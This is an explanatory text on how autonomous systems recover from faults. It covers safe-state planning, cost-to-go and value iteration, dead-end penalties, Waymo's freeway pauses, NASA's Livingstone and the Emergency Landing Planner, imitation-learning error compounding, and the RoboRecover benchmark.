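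A programmer can repair a fault by replacing the action with one whose outcomes are all safe. Such an action must exist because the state is safe, and a forward search that proved the state safe will have found one. For the delivery robot, this means replacing the shortcut with the detour on the original map, and "go" with "wait" on the other, where changing the policy at L would not help.

The repaired policy may reach states that the old one never did and make a bad choice there, so the tester has to run the procedure again. Tests can also miss a fault if none of the runs ends in failure. Schmalz and Jain measured how quickly the algorithms decide whether a state is safe. They did not measure how well policies perform after repair, so their results support only the first part of this process.

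### When no safe route is left

When every remaining route to the goal carries a risk of failure, the machine can stop for good, hold its position until something changes, retreat to a better place, or ask a person for help. Which of these is safe depends on where the machine is.

Suppose the door between S and M is locked, builders have closed the detour, and the robot is in L, the lane used by lorries. If being hit by a lorry also counts as a failure, the robot has the following options.

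| Action at L | Possible outcomes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| shortcut | G or P | 1 |
| wait | still in L, or hit by a lorry | 1 |
| return | S | 0 |

Stopping in the lane fails the test, as the shortcut does. The robot should return to S, where it can wait away from traffic.

In Schmalz and Jain's model, a machine that stops in a goal or another state where a run can end stays there forever, and nothing happens to it. This is reasonable for a parked robot but would be wrong for one standing in traffic. A modeller should list the possible outcomes of waiting in each place, as for any other action.

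Asking for help raises the same problem because the machine may be unsafe while it waits for an answer. A robot that calls for help from L is still in the lane, and a lorry may arrive before a person does. If a machine can't wait safely in a state, it should ask before entering that state. For example, the delivery robot could ask at S whether to set out.

Driverless cars show how difficult it can be to judge when and where to stop. Waymo has had problems both with cars that failed to stop and with cars that stopped in the wrong place. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes cars that stopped for a school bus but moved off too soon, while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Another Waymo filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), reports that on faster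 roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

But stopping can also cause trouble. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) mentions videos of Waymo cars that stopped at intersections during a power cut or got stuck between railway crossings. When the authorities in California close an area to driverless cars because of a public safety issue, any already inside must leave rather than stay put, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

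An autonomous system also needs judgement when a person is giving it instructions. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision involving a Waymo car that had followed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. When that happens, the car has to decide whether the last instruction still applies. On 6 November 2026, Waymo finished updating its software to respond better to such directions.

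### Waymo's freeway pause

In November 2026, Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways across the United States. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already barred them from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones.

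Three cars had recently driven into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car had apparently tried to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic. Waymo extended the pause to its other markets to "evaluate our performance", as Paoletto reports, and planned to continue testing on highways with a trained specialist in each car.

Waymo also issued a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three more. The company said its cars might, in unusual circumstances, enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. It reported no resulting collisions or injuries. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

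In these statements, neither the DMV nor Waymo explained why the cars had entered the closed lanes. Waymo did explain similar incidents from the spring in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It described six events in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs for closed ramps, and an incident on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, when seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction. It attributed the May incident to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The same problems may or may not have caused the autumn incidents.

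The two explanations for May would call for different corrections. If a car enters a closed lane to avoid another hazard, it has chosen a recovery it should have ruled out, and a better ranking of the dangers could prevent this. If the car doesn't recognise the construction zone, it is wrong about which state it is in or which state its next action will lead to, so it could drive in even if it calculated every safety value in its model correctly.

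A car inside a closure may have no obviously safe action. Driving on puts workers at risk, stopping may block their vehicles, and leaving may require crossing a line of cones into fast traffic. To address the spring incidents, Waymo made its cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and made more remote assistance available to cars that had entered one. It also improved its detection of these zones and gave higher priority to avoiding them.

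In the November pause, Waymo's whole fleet retreats from freeways, which prevents further incidents of this kind whatever their cause. Waymo could therefore act before it completed its diagnosis, but it needs evidence that the problem is solved before it resumes freeway driving. After the May incidents, it began updating its software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June, but by October its cars were entering closed lanes again. The DMV will keep the new restriction in place until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

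## Choosing among recovery options by cost

Once the delivery robot has discarded the shortcut as unsafe, it still has to choose between the detour and the return. The return costs 1 and the detour costs 3, but the return takes the robot back to S, where it has to start the whole trip again. To compare the two, a planner has to include the cost of the rest of the trip after each option.

### Cost-to-go

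The cost-to-go of a state is the expected total cost from there until the robot reaches the goal or the run ends. A planner evaluates an option by adding its immediate cost to the cost-to-go of each state it may lead to, weighted by that state's probability. It then picks the option with the lowest sum.

M is one action from the goal, so its cost-to-go is 2, and the detour costs 3 + 2 = 5. The value of the return depends on what the robot does if it slips again. Suppose it takes the detour after any later slip. The cost-to-go of S is then 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.3, and the return costs 1 + 4.3 = 5.3. If the robot's standing rule is to return after every slip, the cost-to-go of S, written J(S), appears on both sides of its own equation:

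J(S) = 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + J(S))

The solution is J(S) = 3.9 / 0.9, or about 4.33, so the return costs about 5.33. The detour is slightly better in both cases.

The same sum determines where a robot in K should rejoin its old plan. The robot should drive to M, because the total cost is 4 + 2 = 6 through M and 3 + 4.3 = 7.3 through S, even though the drive to S has the lower cost.

LaValle (2020), in *The cost of a feedback plan*, also defines a worst-case cost, which is the cost of the most expensive possible run instead of the average. The worst-case cost of returning has no upper limit, as in Aineto and Scala's comparison, although a robot that always returns has an average cost of 4.33 from S. The worst-case measure may be preferable when the planner's probabilities are unreliable.

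By either measure, one policy can be the best from every starting state. LaValle explains that if a policy were optimal from S but another had a lower cost from some state along its route, the robot could switch policies at that state and lower the cost from S too. The planner therefore doesn't need separate policies for trips that begin at S and at K.

### The Bellman equation and value iteration

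The calculations above took the policy as given. To find the best policy, a planner solves the Bellman equation, which must hold for every non-goal state s:

J(s) = min over actions a of [ C(s, a) + sum over outcomes s′ of T(s, a, s′) × J(s′) ]

C(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action ends in s′. The expression in square brackets is the value of one option, and the minimum selects the option with the lowest value. J is 0 at the goal.

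Each state's value depends on the values of others, so the planner can't fill them in one after another. Value iteration starts with a guess for every state. In each sweep, it puts the current values into the right-hand side of the equation and stores the results as the new values. It stops when the values no longer change, or change by less than a chosen amount. The table shows the sweeps for the delivery robot, with the pit's value fixed at 100 and all others starting at zero.

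| Sweep | M | L | S | K | Cheapest action at L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | return |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.9 | 5 | return |
| 3 | 2 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 6 | return |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 4.29 | 6 | detour |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 4.3 | 6 | detour |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.3 | 6 | detour |

The return has the lowest estimated cost for the first three sweeps because the planner still underestimates the cost from S. In the fourth sweep, the return's estimated cost rises to 1 + 4.1 = 5.1, more than the detour's. A planner that stopped after three sweeps would choose the wrong action at L.

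Value iteration updates every state in the model, including K, which the robot can't reach from S. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) compares it with heuristic search, which starts from a known state with cost estimates that are never too high. Heuristic search updates only the states that the most promising policy can reach, so it may never examine large parts of the model.

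### Putting a price on the pit

The table needed a value for the pit, and the Bellman equation can't provide one. LaValle defines the cost of a policy as infinite if there is any chance that it misses the goal. This isn't a problem at L, where the robot can choose the detour. But if every route carries some risk, they all have infinite cost, and the planner can't distinguish a small risk from a large one.

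Kolobov and colleagues analyse one solution, which is to charge a finite penalty, D, for ending in a dead end. The shortcut at L then costs 2 + 0.1D, which equals the detour's cost of 5 when D = 30. The shortcut costs less than the detour only when D is below 30.

The figure of 30 is also the extra cost of the detour for each fall it avoids. Not counting falls, the shortcut costs 2 and the detour costs 3 more, and the detour prevents one fall in every ten visits to L. It is therefore not worth taking if a fall loses only a parcel worth 10, but well worth taking if a fall loses the robot itself, worth 1,000.

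| Penalty D | Cost of the shortcut at L | Choice at L | Cost of setting out from S | Choice at S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | shortcut | 4.04 | give up |
| 10 | 3 | shortcut | 4.1 | go |
| 30 | 5 | shortcut or detour | 4.3 | go |
| 100 | 12 | detour | 4.3 | go |

The first row reflects another rule in Kolobov and colleagues' model. An agent may stop in any state at a cost of D, and it does so when continuing would cost at least as much. With D = 4, the robot stops at S because setting out would cost 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2.4 = 4.04. If it were already in L, it would continue, because the shortcut costs only 2.4 from there.

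Without the option of giving up, a state that can still reach the goal could have a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose D is 100 and a state's only action costs 1.01, reaches the goal one time in a hundred and otherwise ends in a dead end. Its expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01. With the option, the robot stops at a cost of 100. To include the option, the planner only has to replace the usual minimum in the Bellman equation with the smaller of that minimum and D. Kolobov and colleagues prove that the resulting problem is equivalent to an ordinary one in which every state has an extra action that costs D and leads straight to the goal.

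In their example, a traveller has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city that evening. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A regular airline is far cheaper, but a missed connection would mean missing the concert. If that happened, the traveller would lose only the price of the concert ticket, so the airline is the rational choice.

The traveller loses the same amount by staying at home as by getting stuck on the way. For the delivery robot, falling into the pit may be much worse than not delivering. Suppose builders have closed the detour and the return, and the robot can wait at S. A failed delivery costs 10 and a fall costs 1,000. Setting out then has an expected cost of 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.1 × 1,000) = 14, while staying costs 10, so the robot should stay at S. If the modeller uses a single penalty of either 10 or 1,000 for both outcomes, the robot sets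 out, because the expected cost of doing so is 4.1 or 14 respectively, which is less than the penalty for staying.

### Putting success first

People refuse to assign a finite cost to some failures. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where every plan carries some risk of death and the climbers may regard their lives as priceless. An infinite penalty for death would make all plans equally bad, so the planner can instead find the policies most likely to reach the goal, then choose the one with the lowest cost.

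*Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) ranks policies first by their chance of success and then by their average cost over successful runs only. In its example, two actions each give a 95 percent chance of eventual success, one at a cost of 1 and the other at a cost of 2. A third action has a cost of −1, but 95 percent of the time it leads to a dead end, which adds no further cost. A planner that minimises average total cost picks the third action, with an average of −0.9, because most runs fail before they add any positive cost. A planner that puts success first picks the action that costs 1. Successful runs that begin with this action cost about 1.05 on average, including a possible second step.

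On the delivery robot's original map, the detour and the return are both certain to succeed, so a planner that puts success first discards the shortcut and picks the detour, which costs less than the return. A finite penalty above 30 leads to the same policy. Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem of this type has a threshold above which the two approaches give the same policy. Below it, the penalty gives no direct control over the success rate. In their example, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, and another costs 1 and reaches it half the time. With a penalty of 4, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the planner may choose either.

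Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a penalty above the threshold, but they say guessing one is usually easy. In their experiments on 21 problems, a penalty of 500 always produced a policy that was best by both standards. Using this penalty was also at least ten times faster than putting success first directly. Raising the penalty to 500 million changed the running time by a factor of at most 1.5.

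The direct method is slow because maximising the probability of success can leave a planner with too many equally good actions. If the robot can wait at S, waiting doesn't reduce its best chance of delivering later, so "wait" looks as good as "go". But a robot that always waits never delivers anything. The algorithm has to trace all the actions that look best and remove such traps. In a model without dead ends, every action in every state initially looks perfect, so the algorithm has to trace them all.

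Measuring only the cost of successful runs has its own drawback, because it ignores the costs the robot incurs on runs that fail. In 2017, Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux proposed a different second step. According to *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024), their rule also puts success first, but it includes the costs of failed runs up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable.

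The two versions can disagree only if even the best policy sometimes fails. Suppose builders have closed the detour and the return but added a ramp from L to G. The ramp and the shortcut each succeed nine times in ten. The shortcut always costs 2. The ramp costs 1 when the robot climbs it, but 21 when the robot spins its wheels for a long time and then slides into the pit.

| Option at L | Chance of success | Average cost of successful runs | Average cost of all runs |
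|---|---|---|---|
| shortcut | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| ramp | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3 |

Teichteil-Königsbuch's rule selects the ramp, while the 2017 rule selects the shortcut. Counting all runs makes more sense if the robot's owner pays for the battery whether or not the parcel arrives. Counting only successful runs has a narrower use, such as estimating how long customers who receive a parcel wait for it.

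Putting success first also differs from putting safety first. On the map where the robot can wait at S and the only way out of L is the shortcut, waiting never delivers a parcel, while setting out delivers one 99 times in 100. A planner that puts success first therefore sends the robot out, however bad the pit is, whereas the safety filter described earlier keeps it at S.

### Trading some success for a lower cost

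A planner that puts success first will accept any increase in cost for the smallest improvement in its chances. If the detour cost 3,000 and the shortcut failed once in a million attempts, it would still choose the detour. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019) object in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* that neither version of the rule establishes a real compromise between success and cost.

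Their alternative gives each run a utility, a number that is higher for better results, and the planner maximises the average utility. The utility includes a fixed bonus, K_g, if the run reaches the goal, plus an amount that falls as the run's total cost, C, rises. In the version they solve exactly, this amount is e^(λC), where λ is a negative number that the user chooses, so it falls from 1 towards 0 as C grows.

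The bonus limits how much success the planner can give up. In this version, a policy can beat one with a higher chance of success only if its own chance divided by the other's is greater than K_g / (1 + K_g). This ratio must be above about 0.55 with a bonus of 1.2 and above 0.9 with a bonus of 9. With the larger bonus, no saving could make the shortcut preferable to the detour at L.

The difficulty is that the best action now depends on what the robot has already spent. Suppose λ = −0.2, the bonus is 1.2, and a run ending in the pit has a utility of 0.

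| Already spent on reaching L | Utility of the shortcut | Utility of the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.484 | 1.447 | shortcut |
| 5 | 1.302 | 1.335 | detour |

A robot that slips on its first move takes the shortcut. If it had already accumulated a cost of 3 driving back from the loading bay, it would take the detour, because each further unit of cost would reduce its utility by less. A memoryless policy has only one action for L, so it can't include both choices. Freire and colleagues prove that above some accumulated cost, the best policy always puts success first, so the planner needs separate entries only up to that cost. The table can still take a great deal of memory, and they also propose approximate methods that save space with a small loss in performance.

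Otsubo thinks that rules which put success first may be too conservative, and suggests limiting the probability of failure instead. The planner finds the policy with the lowest average cost within that limit. From S, the policy with the shortcut fails on 1 percent of trips and costs an average of 4, excluding any penalty for the pit. The policy with the detour never fails and costs 4.3. With a limit of 1 percent, the robot can use the shortcut. With a limit of 0.5 percent, the best solution is to choose between the two policies by tossing a coin, which gives a failure rate of 0.5 percent and an average cost of 4.15.

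A limit of this kind is easier to explain to a regulator than a penalty or a utility function, but its effect depends on when the planner applies it. With a limit of 5 percent, a robot planning at S can include the shortcut because it will seldom need to use it. If the robot slips and replans from L with the same limit, it can no longer choose the shortcut, which fails 10 percent of the time. A system that replans has to track how much of its original allowance is left, or its recoveries will contradict its plans.

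### Livingstone and the cheapest reconfiguration

A spacecraft can reconfigure itself in many ways after a fault, but some use up parts that nobody can replace. Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, describe Livingstone, a NASA program that looks for the lowest-cost set of commands that will let the spacecraft resume its current task.

Livingstone first uses a model of the system's components to infer which of them have probably failed, given the commands sent and the sensor readings. It then searches for commands that would achieve the current goal, such as "produce thrust", in the next state. Each set of commands has a cost that reflects the resources it uses.

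Williams and Nayak's main example is the engine system of the Cassini spacecraft, which had two main engines. Propellant flow is controlled by latch valves, which can open and close repeatedly, and pyro valves, which use an explosive charge. A pyro valve can change state only once, and firing it takes much more power. Suppose the left engine overheats while providing thrust. Several combinations of valves would start the right engine. The best one fires the two pyro valves that lead to the right engine and opens the remaining latch valves, while other combinations would fire more pyro valves than necessary.

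Livingstone tests candidate sets of commands in order of increasing cost, so the first one that works is the lowest-cost recovery. When a candidate fails, the program identifies which part of it caused the failure and skips every other candidate that contains that part. Williams and Nayak tried this on a simulated spacecraft with 80 components in seven failure scenarios. Livingstone checked 4 to 20 candidates to find each recovery, which took 1.6 to 6.1 seconds on a workstation of the time.

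Livingstone is fast partly because it looks only one step ahead, comparing immediate costs without calculating a cost-to-go. If the spacecraft fires a pyro valve today, it may be unable to isolate a leak next year, and the search doesn't account for this. The modeller has to account for it by giving the pyro valve a high cost. That cost then covers both the power used now and the options lost later. The right value for the lost options changes during the mission, because a spare valve is worth more at the beginning than on the last day.

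Livingstone flew on NASA's Deep Space 1 in May 1999 as part of the Remote Agent, which also included a planner and an executive, the program that carried out the plans. According to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999), when a task failed, the executive could try another method or ask Livingstone for a recovery action. If neither worked, the executive abandoned the plan, tried to put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan.

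All the planned failures were simulated, though they looked real to the software. In one, a switch appeared to be stuck so that the camera wouldn't turn off, and the planner made a new plan that left it on. The first run ended early for an unrelated reason: two parts of the executive were each waiting for the other, and the Remote Agent didn't shut down the ion engine when it should have. This error had never appeared in ground tests, despite thousands of chances. The team designed a second, six-hour run with three simulated failures. Together, the two runs met all the experiment's objectives, which included detecting failures and recovering from them, but not measuring whether Livingstone chose the lowest-cost recoveries available. The flight is therefore evidence that the method can work on a real spacecraft, but not that its cost values were right.

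### Ranking emergency landings

When an aircraft is damaged, pilots may have to choose among hundreds of runways. The Emergency Landing Planner, a NASA research program, ranks the options by risk and leaves the decision to the crew. *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft* (Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues, 2009) measures risk as the expected number of deaths, so it can add the danger to people on the ground to the danger to those on board.

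For each leg of the route, the program estimates the probability that the pilots keep control. Each nautical mile of light weather multiplies this probability by 0.9, and each mile of extreme weather by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A further factor of 0.99 per mile allows for the damage getting worse. Five miles of extreme weather reduce the chance of success to about 7 percent, while an extra 20 miles of clear air reduce it only to about 82 percent. In one test over Arizona, the program recommended flying around a line of thunderstorms to a runway at Flagstaff, although another runway there was closer and had better winds. When the researchers reduced the aircraft's range too far for it to go around the storms, the program switched to Winslow.

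The remaining stages have their own formulas:

- **Approach.** The risk is (0.1N + B) × (1 − P), where N is the number of people per square mile below the approach, B is the number on board, and P is the probability of a successful approach. The program assumes that a crash kills everyone in a tenth of a square mile.
- **Visibility.** Visibility of three miles or more adds no risk. Below that, the chance of success falls steadily, reaching zero at half a mile.
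- **Runway.** The aircraft needs about 40 feet of runway for each knot of approach speed, after subtracting the headwind. If the runway is too short, the chance of success falls in proportion. Crosswinds, high speed and a narrow runway reduce it further.
- **Emergency services.** If the probability of a good landing is 0.8, the program keeps that figure for an airport with good facilities and squares it, to 0.64, for one with none.

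The approach formula includes a moral judgement, because it counts every death equally. Suppose an aircraft carries 150 people, and one approach crosses a district with 5,000 people per square mile, where a crash would also kill 500 people on the ground. With a 1 percent chance of a crash, the expected loss is 650 × 0.01 = 6.5 deaths. Another approach over empty land has a 4 percent chance of a crash, so the expected loss is 150 × 0.04 = 6 deaths. The program selects the second approach, although it is four times as dangerous for the passengers.

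Meuleau and colleagues use the numbers to rank the options roughly and didn't intend to show them to pilots. This is sensible, because the absolute values are hard to believe. The factor of 0.99 per mile, which they describe as a mild bias towards closer airports, would by itself give an aircraft only a 37 percent chance of surviving a 100-mile flight. A ranking can still be useful if its probabilities are wrong in similar ways for every option.

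*The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment* (Meuleau, Neukom et al., 2011) describes a 2010 test of the program with five crews of airline pilots in a full-motion simulator. Each crew flew up to 16 combinations of damage, weather, location and decision aid. The simplest aid only listed nearby airports by runway length.

In mild weather, the planner gave no measurable advantage, because a large airport nearby was usually the best choice and the pilots could find it themselves. In bad weather, pilots generally decided faster with the planner. In a few very difficult cases, crews took more than 20 minutes to decide with the simplest aid and four or five with the planner. The severity of the damage made no clear difference. The researchers warn that many of the results are anecdotal, because there were few runs and the pilots grew tired and came to know the scenarios.

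The clearest support for the risk model came from crews who disagreed with it. Several chose a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs, which the planner had ranked low because of blowing snow, one-mile visibility and a strong crosswind, and nearly all of them crashed. Crews who chose the top-ranked option, a 7,000-foot runway with good visibility and a strong headwind, generally landed successfully. Under the 2009 formula, one-mile visibility alone cuts the chance of a successful approach to 20 percent, and runway length beyond what the aircraft needs can't make up for that.

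### Wrong, missing and changing costs

The same experiment exposed mistakes in the risk model. Meuleau and colleagues concluded that it should give more weight to touchdown speed, because tyres may burst, and to crosswinds and gusts when the rudder is damaged. The model also left out rough ground near the approach path, which the pilots considered. In hindsight, the researchers would have started by having pilots fly many approaches with different kinds of damage, so that they could correct the model before testing it as a decision aid.

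An error in the probability of a heavily penalised outcome can matter much more than a small error in a cost estimate. Suppose the delivery robot's modeller estimates the cost of the detour as 3.4 instead of 3. Since 5.33 is less than 5.4, the planner then has the robot return every time it slips. This adds about 0.33 to the cost of each slip. Now suppose that D = 100 and the modeller thinks the shortcut leads to the pit 2 percent of the time, when the true figure is 10 percent. The planner values the shortcut at 4 and chooses it, but it really costs 12, which is 7 more than the detour. The penalty multiplies any error in the probability, so a modeller with limited time should check the rare, serious outcomes first.

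A planner treats any cost missing from its model as zero. A robot that ignores the cost-to-go drives from K to S and incurs a total cost of 7.3 instead of 6. A landing planner that ignores other aircraft may choose a route through crowded airspace. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) presents a planner that minimises disruption to air traffic while also accounting for risk on the ground. Each added cost must be weighed against the others. A small reduction in delays should not outweigh a serious danger, and the 2009 landing planner treated convenience to the airline and its passengers as purely secondary.

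Costs can also change while the machine carries out its choice. Meuleau and colleagues describe an aircraft with a damaged left wing that is leaking fuel. At first the wing has too little lift, and the aircraft tends to roll left. As the fuel drains, the wing becomes lighter, until the aircraft tends to roll right. Whether a crosswind from the left or the right is better depends on when the aircraft reaches the runway, so the planner has to estimate the arrival time before it can estimate the landing risk.

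### Near-ties and switching back and forth

When two recovery options cost almost the same, choosing the worse one does little harm, but repeatedly switching between them can. If costs are exact and unchanging and the route has no chance events, the robot never has a reason to turn back, because each action on the best route lowers the cost-to-go by exactly that action's cost. Repeated switching becomes a risk when the robot keeps re-estimating its costs from noisy readings.

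Suppose the robot in L updates its cost estimates several times a second, and each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.4. The true costs are 5 for the detour and 5.3 for the return, but after one update they may appear to be 5.4 and 4.9, so the robot turns towards S. After the next update the order reverses, and the robot turns round again. Each turn uses battery charge without bringing the parcel closer to G.

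Once the robot has spent 0.25 on the detour, finishing it costs 4.75, while going back to L and then returning to S would cost 5.55. The gap of 0.8 is as large as the two errors combined, so a bad reading can no longer make going back appear to cost less. A robot that reconsiders only after covering some distance is therefore less likely to switch back and forth between the options than one that reconsiders constantly.

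Another remedy is to switch only when the alternative looks better by more than a fixed margin. If each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.4, a margin of 0.8 prevents the robot from switching back and forth because of noise alone. However, the robot may then keep to an option that is up to 1.6 worse than the alternative. That is probably acceptable for a parcel delivery, but the margin should apply only to differences in cost. If a person steps into the detour or a lorry turns into the lane, the robot should act at once.

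An aircraft's recovery options can change while its pilots hesitate. In one of the simulator runs, damage to the left wing made right turns difficult. The planner's route at that moment included a right turn towards the runway. By the time the pilots had decided, that turn was no longer practical, and they reached the same runway by turning left.

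## Recovery when the policy is learned

The planners described so far start from a model that lists the available actions and their outcomes. Many robots and software agents have no such model and instead use a neural network, trained on examples or by trial and error, that turns each observation directly into an action.

A neural network policy is total because it runs a fixed sequence of calculations that turns any input in the right format into a score for each action or a set of motor commands. Suppose the delivery robot learns from recordings of a skilled driver who never slipped into the side lane, L. If the robot slips into L, its network still selects an action, which might be the detour, the shortcut or "go", even though "go" doesn't apply in L. Training did nothing to favour the detour, because the recordings contain no examples from L.

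A neural network gives an action for every state, just as a table does when every empty entry is filled with "wait". This removes a useful warning, because an empty entry would have shown that the policy didn't cover that state. With a network, the robot keeps driving unless a separate monitor detects that something is wrong.

### How small errors compound

In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's actions from demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded state and action as a separate training example. But once the program is in control, its own actions determine which states come next. One mistake can take it to a state unlike any in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make another.

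Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses the wrong action with average probability e in the states that the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²e.

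With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 10, out of a possible 100. If each mistake cost 1 and had no later effect, the extra cost would be Te = 0.1.

The learner reaches the limit of 10 if it makes all its mistakes on the first step and never recovers. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps then means a 10 percent chance of going wrong on the first step and losing all 100. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the learner never recovers from its first one, it loses about 4.9 steps on average, nearly 50 times what it would lose if mistakes did not compound.

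Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed training the learner on its own mistakes. Their method, DAgger, works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states, and add the answers to the training data.
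4. Train a new policy on all the data, and go back to step 2.

The bound on the extra cost becomes uTe, where e is the error rate in the states the learner itself visits and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost-to-go if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 3, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.3.

The benefit depends on whether the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. For the delivery robot in L, choosing the return instead of the detour adds about 0.3 to the cost-to-go, while choosing the shortcut adds 7 if the pit has a penalty of 100. If one mistake can spoil the rest of the run, u may be as large as T, and the bound is T²e again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, asking the expert during training does not improve on behaviour cloning.

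DAgger also requires letting an imperfect policy control the system. This was easy for Ross and colleagues, who tested it in the video games Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros., but it would be risky with a physical robot near a pit.

Later theory has identified both better and worse cases. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), when states and actions are discrete, changing the training objective alone can stop the penalty from growing with the length of the task. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when robots choose continuous movements, the error in some tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps, even if the demonstrations are arbitrarily long. The action-chunking paper therefore has the robot carry out several predicted actions at a time and adds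 some exploration away from the expert's usual path to the demonstrations.

### Testing robots from the middle of a mistake

Most tests of learned robot policies begin from a prepared starting state, which is like testing the delivery robot only from S. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts the test after something has gone wrong. The benchmark contains 2,000 such situations for simulated robot arms, half in the RoboTwin task set and half in the LIBERO task set. Each half has 800 for training and 200 for testing.

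The deviations all come from the robot's movements, not from editing the simulator's state. For RoboTwin, they come from failed attempts by existing policies. For LIBERO, the researchers also added random errors to the arm's movements during the first 150 steps of some attempts, and had people steer the arm into rarer deviations. The same people then finished the task to show that recovery was possible.

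Three annotators marked the point in each attempt where the robot went off course for good. To test a policy, the program resets the simulator, replays the recorded actions up to that point, and hands control to the policy, which receives the original instruction and a full allowance of steps.

Each situation has two labels. The recovery stage is the part of the task that the robot must resume: approaching an object, making contact with it, moving it or placing it. The deviation type describes what is wrong:

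- **Wrong target:** the robot is dealing with the wrong object or place.
- **Wrong pose:** the arm is badly positioned relative to the object.
- **Stage rollback:** the robot has lost its grip or undone earlier progress.
- **Scene change:** the robot has altered the scene, so its previous course of action no longer works.

Li and colleagues tested six policies on each set of tasks. Most were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The others were world-action models, which also learn how scenes change over time.

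| Tasks | Policy | Success from normal starts | Success from deviated states |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin | X-VLA | 54.3% | 49.8% |
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VLA | 64.3% | 43.2% |
| RoboTwin | SmolVLA | 42.7% | 33.0% |
| RoboTwin | π0.5 | 34.5% | 32.6% |
| RoboTwin | Fast-WAM | 81.0% | 49.3% |
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VA | 83.8% | 59.5% |
| LIBERO | π0 | 85.2% | 37.8% |
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 94.2% | 64.4% |
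| LIBERO | Being-H0.5 | 91.7% | 46.8% |
| LIBERO | UnifoLM | 98.8% | 48.0% |
| LIBERO | Cosmos-Policy | 97.8% | 52.1% |
| LIBERO | Fast-WAM | 96.8% | 54.0% |

Every policy did worse from deviated states than from normal starts, and success from normal starts predicted recovery poorly. On LIBERO, UnifoLM almost never failed from a normal start but recovered less than half the time. π0.5 ranked fourth from normal starts but first at recovery.

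These figures don't estimate how often a working robot would recover. Li and colleagues left out situations with irreversible damage. They also ran four policies five times each from every remaining situation and kept only the situations where 2 to 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded, which removed the easiest and hardest cases.

The comparison between policies is also uneven. All the RoboTwin situations came from failures of four of the tested policies, so these four had to recover from some of their own mistakes. They did so only 15 to 20 percent of the time, while the best other policy succeeded 58 to 70 percent of the time from the same situations. None of the failures came from LingBot-VA, which may explain part of its lead.

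The result suggests letting the same policy try again is often a poor way to recover. If a program could pick the best of the six policies for each situation, it would succeed in 95.6 percent of the RoboTwin cases and 91.8 percent of the LIBERO cases. Li and colleagues calculated these rates after seeing the results, so no real system could make those choices. The best policy also depended on the stage of the task. LingBot-VA recovered from a wrong pose 86 percent of the time while approaching an object, but only 22 percent of the time while placing one. Fast-WAM recovered 65 percent of the time while placing an object.

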